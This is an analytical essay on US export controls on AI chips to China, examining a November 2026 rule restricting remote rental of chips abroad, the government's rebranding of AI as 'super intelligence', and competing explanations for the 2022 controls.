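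McGuire replied that the controls become more punishing as training grows more expensive. If the cost of the largest training run quadruples every year, it doubles every six months. When the largest run costs $1 billion, a company six months behind has to spend $500 million. McGuire said private estimates put DeepSeek's real costs at about that much. Two years later, the largest run would cost $16 billion, and the company would need $8 billion to stay six months behind. It would also need far more chips, which the controls restrict.

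McGuire's best evidence was that Chinese AI companies themselves said they were short of computing power. That is good evidence that the controls hurt them, but not that the controls will produce a large American lead. Chinese companies can compensate by training models on the outputs of American ones, finding more efficient methods or buying from Huawei. McGuire's theory predicts that the gap will widen as training costs rise. If it stayed at three to six months while costs grew many times over, that would count heavily against his theory.

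Fast progress makes any delay more valuable, because models can improve greatly in even six months. But it also makes the delay harder for China to accept, which gives Beijing a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips and build its own.

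## What does the November 2026 rule mean by "super intelligence"?

In the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, "super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI. The rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips in other countries. In its summary and opening pages, officials justified this by citing military and intelligence dangers but did not predict how capable AI would become or when.

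### What the rule changed

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not freely buy, and the rule closes most of that gap. The restrictions on buying already covered these companies' foreign subsidiaries, as BIS clarified in May 2026.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Officials will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data center changes its customers later, even if the data center's owner took no part in the original export. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

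The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s, few enough to fit in three of the company's 72-chip racks.

If each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. Training the newest American models very probably required more than 10^26 operations, which would take the same 760 chips more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power in one place to train a model that would have been impressive in late 2024, but not nearly enough to compete with the leading American companies.

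The limit applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Splitting a large cluster between two buildings therefore does not avoid the limit.

The rule newly requires chip licenses for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The commerce secretary can also add countries to this list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

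When a chip foundry makes an advanced processor for a designer that the US government has not approved, the regulations presume that the processor is a restricted data center chip. The new rule also gives the foundry fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its parent company is in certain countries. Huawei had used shell companies to get chips from TSMC, so relying on a designer's stated identity was an obvious weakness.

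Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, including its worldwide license requirement and 4E091, the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the two surviving parts are a license exception for companies that make advanced chips and computers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

### The reasons officials gave

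The Bureau of Industry and Security published a separate reason for each of the main changes.

| Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Licenses for remote access | Rented computing power can train and run advanced models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation |
| Exemption for commercial recommender systems | They "do not pose the same national security threat" |
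| Licenses for five more countries | The risk of diversion there is higher than normal |
| Tighter checks by foundries | The government needs oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries |
| Repeal of the diffusion framework | BIS had announced the repeal in May 2025 and had never enforced the framework |

None of these reasons depends on when AI will reach a particular level. Officials accurately called the remote access control "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company may not buy 10,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chips there. This argument was equally good in 2022, when the gap already existed.

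The Bureau of Industry and Security did mention speed in the press release, writing that "rapid advancement" in cloud computing and AI infrastructure had made remote access to American computing power increasingly possible. This describes past changes in how companies deliver computing power, not future ones.

The threshold addresses some of the stated dangers better than others. It is well suited to stopping Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips, but it does much less to stop someone from running a finished model. Eleven H100s can hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so 760 could hold 69 copies. That is more than enough for a group that wants help with one weapon or one cyberattack, though other rules may still require a license if the supplier knows that its customer is working on weapons.

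The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that large models were the main concern. These systems choose which product a shopper sees or which video plays next, and they can use many chips. A Chinese social media company can keep renting any number of chips abroad for them. The exemption is hard to square with the worry about "weaponized disinformation", since recommender systems decide which posts people see. Presumably officials were thinking of models that write false stories or make fake videos, or they did not want to disrupt ordinary commerce.

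### How AI became "super intelligence"

According to a footnote in the rule, the term comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed in September. The order uses an existing legal definition of AI. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The definition requires no particular level of ability, so even the recommender systems that the rule exempts legally count as super intelligence.

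Wiley concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. The 2026 chip rules support this. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the January rule called chips such as the H200 "AI commodities". In November, officials called the same category of chips "SI" items, though the chips and their codes, 3A090 and 4A090, had not changed.

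The history of the name also suggests a rebranding. Stanciuc reported that Trump proposed it in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65 percent chose "super". The order mentions no other consultation.

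The name of the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force that Trump announced on October 4, uses the term in the same way. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By early December, the task force had told developers of the most advanced AI to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That deadline shows concern about the models companies were already building, but it does not establish that anyone on the task force expected AI far beyond human ability soon, though some may have.

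Trump has treated the name as more than a label. On December 4 he called it "a much more accurate term" and added, "Sometimes it might be too super," according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). He evidently thinks AI is impressive and perhaps dangerous. But he was describing AI in general, and he did not say it had passed human ability or would do so by a certain date.

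The overlap with the older meaning causes confusion. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term. Giella found some agencies still using "AI" in December. She also reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned that superintelligence, in the older sense, was coming soon. If a federal official now says that super intelligence will transform the armed forces by 2030, a listener cannot tell from the term alone whether the official is forecasting superhuman machines or better software.

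The meaning could still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, and that period ended on November 28. Wiley expects the definition to draw on a speech he gave to the UN Security Council in September, in which he linked continued advances in "SI" to economic growth and scientific discovery. A new definition might include a claim about capability, but it would have little effect on which chips need a license, because that depends on the chips' technical features.

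### Scoring the words and the claim

A phrase like "advanced SI models" scores 0 on the scale of explicitness because the footnote rules out its ordinary sense. In that sense, it would imply that superintelligence had already arrived, which would go beyond even a level 3 forecast.

The claim needs its own score, because an official could make a bold forecast in either the new vocabulary or the old. It is easier to judge with "SI" replaced by "AI". The most important sentence then states that computing power can be used to train and run advanced AI models capable of supporting activities that could threaten US national security. This also scores 0, because it describes what people can do with chips and models without claiming that AI will become more capable or that the next few years will be decisive.

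By this measure, the summary and opening pages are less forward-looking than the December 2024 announcement, in which BIS wrote that advanced AI might change the future of warfare. They are also far less specific than the diffusion framework, in which BIS warned about the next generation of models. The new rule removed the control that BIS had based on that warning. On a literal reading of "super intelligence", removing that control would be very strange, because the weights of a superintelligent model would be among the most dangerous things a company could export.

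### Who wrote the rule, and why then?

In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and security staff, had ordered and drafted the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

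The press release does not explain the arrangement. The White House may have lost patience with the Commerce Department, since Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly stalled other limits on Nvidia's sales. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing such a rule. Treasury and the NSC may have taken over an existing draft, or the press release may understate BIS's contribution.

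The rule's authorship offers some evidence about why timeline forecasts are missing. If BIS's own habits had kept them out of earlier rules, a rule written outside BIS might have contained one. Treasury Secretary Bessent sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so his department had good reason to think about the most advanced AI. Treasury's drafters still opened with the familiar case about weapons and cyberattacks. This evidence is modest, because they were writing under the same export control law and may have copied earlier wording.

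The rule's timing has an ordinary explanation. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a controversy involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

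The controversy can at most have sped up the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that officials might share a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" with industry as soon as September, and BIS had been asking cloud companies about the problem since 2023.

### How companies, lawyers and China responded

Lawyers worried most about past business, because data center companies had relied on BIS's 2009 conclusion about renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster warned that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. The firm advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites by the January 19, 2027 deadline.

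The firm also describes a broader purpose than officials did. It says the rule is part of a long effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier AI, which has both military and civilian uses, because such AI could affect the struggle between the two countries. That is a reasonable inference from the design of the controls since 2023, but it is an outsider's account of the motive.

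Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The older term he used, "AI chips", describes the products in the press release just as well.

On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

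In an early estimate, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China in its last reported quarter. Some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licenses.

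SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them abroad. This would be a sensible response to the threshold, because a company can run a finished model across many separate data centers, each below the limit, but needs thousands of closely connected chips to train a large one.

How much the rule slows Chinese training then depends on how many good chips are already in China. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached the country. If each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be about 750,000 chips, nearly a thousand times as many as a Chinese company can still rent at one foreign site without a license.

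## What best explains the controls?

The October 2022 rule probably had more than one cause. A belief that more computing power would keep producing better AI best explains how officials defined the restricted chips, while older worries about China's military and industry better explain the limits on chipmaking machines. Officials could support the whole package for different reasons.

### Five explanations

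The simplest explanation is that BIS meant what it wrote about the Chinese military. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* makes the best case for this. American companies obeyed the older rules against selling to military users, but Chinese resellers kept getting the chips to the military. CSIS concluded that blocking sales to the whole country was "overdue".

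A second explanation is that White House officials wanted the controls because they believed in AI scaling or expected AGI, and used military language to justify them. The historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, has moved toward part of this view. When Bluhm (2022) asked him what was behind the controls, he first cited the military balance, which he said had shifted dramatically in Beijing's favor over two decades. He gave a similar answer in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, saying that slowing China's chip industry was one of the few ways to influence its military and intelligence capabilities over five to ten years.

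By July 2025 Miller was emphasizing AI. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he wrote that the October 2022 rule turned a policy of broad containment into one explicitly aimed at China's AI industry. He attributed the change to officials' growing awareness that AI progress depended on computing power. He said they had been following the scaling laws closely, but did not say they expected AGI soon.

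Chivvis (2026), a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China strategy that draws on interviews with officials, describes the restrictions as a tool for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". It identifies the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) as a central driver of the policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the controls are about the pursuit of advanced AI and not primarily about semiconductors, but it is an outside analysis of what is at stake.

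Other writers see the controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and industry in general. In October 2022, the NZ Herald compared the effort to what the United States did to Soviet industries during the Cold War. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the early controls as protecting an American "comparative advantage" in AI chips.

Gregory Allen's October 2022 analysis for CSIS is the most detailed account of this kind, though it also supports the first two explanations. Allen described four "chokeholds" on AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines and the parts for those machines. He wrote that the government was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". But he also accepted the military reason for banning sales to everyone in China, and he concluded that the administration "believes the hype" about AI's power to transform the world.

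The fourth explanation concerns where officials got their ideas. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Researchers concerned with AI risk developed this idea. One of them was Jack Clark, who helped write an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and later co-founded Anthropic. According to the Cairo Review, the worry that anyone might misuse AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a worry about China, and former staff of CSET, the Georgetown center, then drove the policy from inside the government.

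Transformer writes that a cluster of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. It names former Google chief Eric Schmidt, CSET and the research organization RAND, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND.

Finally, different officials may have wanted the controls for different reasons. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Biden had presented them partly as a way to make American industry competitive again, while the Pentagon and the NSC had "a second agenda: arms control". They hoped to slow China's work on AI weapons, gain time to agree on rules for military AI, and guard against computers that lock out their human creators. The article is useful evidence because it appeared in May 2023, before officials began giving long interviews about AGI, though five months after ChatGPT's release.

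### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Chips restricted | Buyers restricted | Timing | Chipmaking machines | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military reasons | Those useful for simulation, intelligence and weapons | The military, or everyone if chips leak to it | After a military shock | Limits on machines that make militarily useful chips | The Pentagon leads |
| Belief in scaling or AGI | Those that work well in large training clusters | All AI developers | Once officials accept the scaling laws | Limits on machines that can make AI chips | AI specialists lead and others doubt them |
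| Broad containment | Advanced chips of many kinds | Everyone | When China starts to catch up | Limits across the whole industry | Economic agencies support strict limits |
| AI-risk network or AI companies | Those the network or companies proposed restricting | All AI developers | After the network's members take office | Limits that match the network's papers | The network's members lead |
| Different reasons, one measure | Those that several agencies can justify restricting | Everyone, if several reasons point that way | When enough agencies agree | A mixture of limits | Agencies agree to act but argue about how far to go |
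| **What happened** | Powerful data center chips with fast links | Everyone in China | Eight weeks before ChatGPT | Limits on machines for processors and two kinds of memory | The NSC led, and Treasury and Commerce wanted less |

### What the chip test reveals

The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high total processing performance with fast links to other chips. Both conditions suggest that officials were thinking about large AI models.

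Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. AI developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so on those numbers alone its score would be:

19.5 × 64 = 1,248

That is about a quarter of the rule's limit of 4,800. The A100 fell under the control because of its speed on the short numbers used in AI. A top Intel server processor of the time scored about 200 and remained outside the chip test. It was the successor to the kind that a Chinese military university had obtained through shell companies. BIS dealt with such processors through its separate control on supercomputers, whose performance it measured in 64-bit and 32-bit operations.

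The condition about fast links is also hard to explain if officials were mainly worried about small military AI systems, because a laboratory can train those on a few chips, so slower links would hardly matter.

But the same design can serve nuclear simulation, because a large simulation also runs on thousands of processors that keep exchanging results and so benefits from fast links. Some chips are good at both jobs. AMD's MI250X, which powers the American supercomputer Frontier, performs about 96 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Those operations alone would give it a score of about 6,100, which exceeds the limit.

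The link condition may also have had the more practical purpose of sparing the powerful chips in game consoles. BIS dropped the condition in 2023 and began considering whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centers, which also spared most consumer products.

The chip test is therefore moderate evidence that officials had large-scale AI in mind and not only bomb simulation. It can't show whether they wanted to stop a Chinese AGI or a Chinese military planning system, because developers would train both on the same kind of cluster.

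### Why did officials ban sales to everyone in China?

Officials would ban all sales if they worried about the Chinese military, because civilian buyers pass chips on to it, or if they worried about Chinese AI, because civilian companies train the largest models. The lack of any distinction between buyers is therefore little evidence of which worry came first.

The best evidence in the 2022 rule against the scaling explanation is the two gaps it left. Allen noticed in October 2022 that the rule stopped an American company from equipping its own data center in China but did not stop a Chinese company from equipping one in India. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. If the main aim was to stop them from training large models, officials had left open two obvious ways to do it. But BIS may not yet have worked out how to close the gaps. It closed the first a year later and most of the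 second in 2026.

The later restrictions on overseas computing fit a concern about large AI models better than a narrow concern about China's army. A company trying to match the largest American models needs far more chips than it can easily get in China, while a military contractor could do part of its model training on chips already there. The Cairo Review goes further, using the overseas gaps to argue that the military justification was misplaced. It reasons that no government would let its military contractors send sensitive data to a foreign cloud service, so restrictions on overseas computing must be aimed at commercial AI. But a contractor could train a model abroad on public data, copy the weights home and add the secret data there.

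### Did the timing depend on AI?

The rule came out before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots can't have caused it. Chivvis reports that the NSC's senior committee approved an internal technology strategy in the summer of 2021 and that an initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. The officials behind the plan had seen GPT-3, and according to Chivvis they assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power. They thought small actions early in this growth would have large effects later.

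The early date does not rule out the other explanations, since officials could worry about Chinese missiles before ChatGPT existed. The final trigger also seems to have been military. In August 2022, China fired missiles over and around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. One official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. The NZ Herald adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made a Chinese attack on Taiwan seem more real to American officials.

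The delay suggests that many senior officials did not share the technology staff's sense of urgency. If the compute used for the largest training runs quadruples every year, it roughly tripled in the ten months between the end of 2021 and the release of the rule. People who thought it was crucial to act while training compute was still lower would have considered that wait very damaging.

The evidence that officials believed in scaling in 2022 is stronger than the evidence that they believed AGI was near. Even Transformer, which emphasizes AGI, writes that key members of the administration became "increasingly concerned" about it after ChatGPT came out. Transformer also mistakenly says that the October 2022 rule restricted model weights, which BIS did not restrict until January 2025. This mistake makes the first rule look more closely connected to later worries about AGI than it was.

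### What the limits on chipmaking machines add

The United States was restricting China's chip industry well before most officials had heard of scaling laws. Miller dates the current phase to 2018, when Washington began urging the Netherlands not to let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The goals of the first Trump administration's controls did not require a view about AI. According to a CSIS analysis of Huawei's 2023 smartphone, the controls were meant to stop Huawei and SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nanometers, as well as chips for 5G phones.

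Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 rule at the White House, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that it built on the Trump administration's action against Huawei. In 2020, he said, that administration discovered it could cut Huawei off from TSMC because TSMC used American technology. Biden's officials extended the method from one company to all of China, but only for certain kinds of chips.

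McGuire also called the chipmaking machines "the foundation" of the policy. A ban on selling AI chips would soon lose its effect if China could make equally good ones, so someone who cared only about AI would still want to restrict the machines. Concern about AI therefore explains the limits on processor factories well.

Concern about AI does less to explain the limits on factories making flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. AI data centers need a lot of storage, but they can use more of the older flash chips, while slower processors and links slow training much more. The obvious target was YMTC, a Chinese company that Apple had recently considered as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. Allen thought the government was trying to put YMTC's most advanced factories out of business, and Miller cited the company's "impressive strides" as one reason for the timing of the controls.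 This is the best evidence that officials also wanted to hold back China's chip industry for its own sake.

The containment explanation doesn't easily explain how much the rule allowed. Chinese factories could keep making older chips, and Chinese companies could keep buying most foreign chips. Allen contrasted the controls with those on Russia earlier in 2022, which he said were meant to cause a recession. In his Noahpinion interview, Miller described a "sweet spot" in which the controls slowed China's technology while China still spent many billions of dollars a year on American chips. A government that wanted to damage China's economy as a whole would have had little reason to allow those sales.

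Containment explains the controls much better if it means staying as far ahead as possible in a few important technologies. But Jake Sullivan had publicly announced that goal three weeks before the rule, so it was hardly a hidden motive.

The two halves of the rule also work at different speeds. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. A ban on finished chips matters most if it arrives soon, while limits on chipmaking machines matter more if it takes longer, because China already had many machines and would take years to build its own replacements. Officials covered both possibilities by imposing both controls at once, as one would expect if they were unsure or disagreed about when transformative AI would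 arrive.

### The dispute inside the government

According to Chivvis, the agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC and the departments of Defense, State and Energy wanted strict limits. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US trade representative were more cautious.

Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would give Washington more influence in later negotiations about AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also favored looser controls, although Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under her, defended the final rule firmly in public. If the controls had been a general economic attack on China, the economic agencies would probably have been more enthusiastic about them.

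Biden sided with the security agencies. Chivvis reports that Biden considered it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. His staff may have been thinking about scaling laws, but he could approve the rule for an unrelated reason.

Even the staff had different forecasts. McGuire said some of his colleagues were completely convinced that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it was a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". He said they all thought the controls would be worthwhile either way. If he remembers this correctly, at least the people who worked most closely on the policy did not need a confident forecast to support it.

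The evidence therefore best fits the explanation that officials agreed on the controls for different reasons. That fit is weaker support than it seems, because a mixture of motives can explain almost any rule, but the records could still disprove this explanation. If the classified papers from 2021 showed that the Pentagon and the State Department supported strict limits only after the NSC had persuaded them about AI scaling, the scaling explanation would be better.

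None of these motives explains why the government chose export controls in particular. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that countries' laws and institutions shape their choices as much as foreign threats do. In the United States, the president's officials can impose export controls on their own, but Congress must fund large subsidies. Bradford and colleagues therefore expect the US government to keep preferring controls to large-scale industrial policy, whatever it fears from China.

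### Did AI-risk researchers or companies shape the policy?

It is well established that former CSET staff held important White House jobs and that Open Philanthropy funded CSET, but these facts do not show that the funder shaped the rule. People who already thought chips and AI were crucial had good reason to work at CSET, and a foundation with similar views had good reason to fund it. Showing influence would require evidence that this network changed officials' minds or supplied the rule's wording.

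CSET's early advice also differed from what its former staff did in office. In 2020, Saif Khan and a co-author recommended keeping China dependent on chips from democracies. This advice was closer to the Treasury's position in 2021 than to the ban that Khan's White House colleagues pushed through. Researchers on compute governance did not all agree either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported the objection that the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent, along with the reply that China had been trying to become independent long before the controls.

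Chip companies clearly did not get what they wanted. An NSC official told Chivvis that lobbying by firms such as Nvidia was a "scorched-earth campaign", which helped to delay the rule and make its rollout more cautious. In his introduction to Slesinger's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, the ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider wrote that the most remarkable thing about the restrictions may be that they happened at all, given how much Intel and Nvidia stood to lose.

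AI companies are more plausible candidates, since controls hold back their Chinese competitors. Chivvis reports that the NSC used informal channels to the leading AI laboratories when it assessed the risks, which gave the laboratories a chance to influence the policy, but does not report that they asked for the controls. Transformer's early examples of companies talking about a race with China concern other requests. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind, and defense contractors later used the race to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Cairo Review says that Anthropic's interest in compute governance intensified in response to China's rapid progress, and its examples of that progress are DeepSeek models from late 2024 and early 2025. This interest could help explain the later debate but not the 2022 rule.

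The people in the White House probably mattered, wherever their ideas came from. In September 2025, The Wire China reported that the Trump administration had gutted the NSC and other bodies that used to drive export controls. In the same months, officials reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. This is imperfect evidence that the staff mattered, because the president had changed too. In November 2026, a rebuilt or at least more active NSC helped draft the limits on renting chips abroad, under the same president who had approved the H200 sales.
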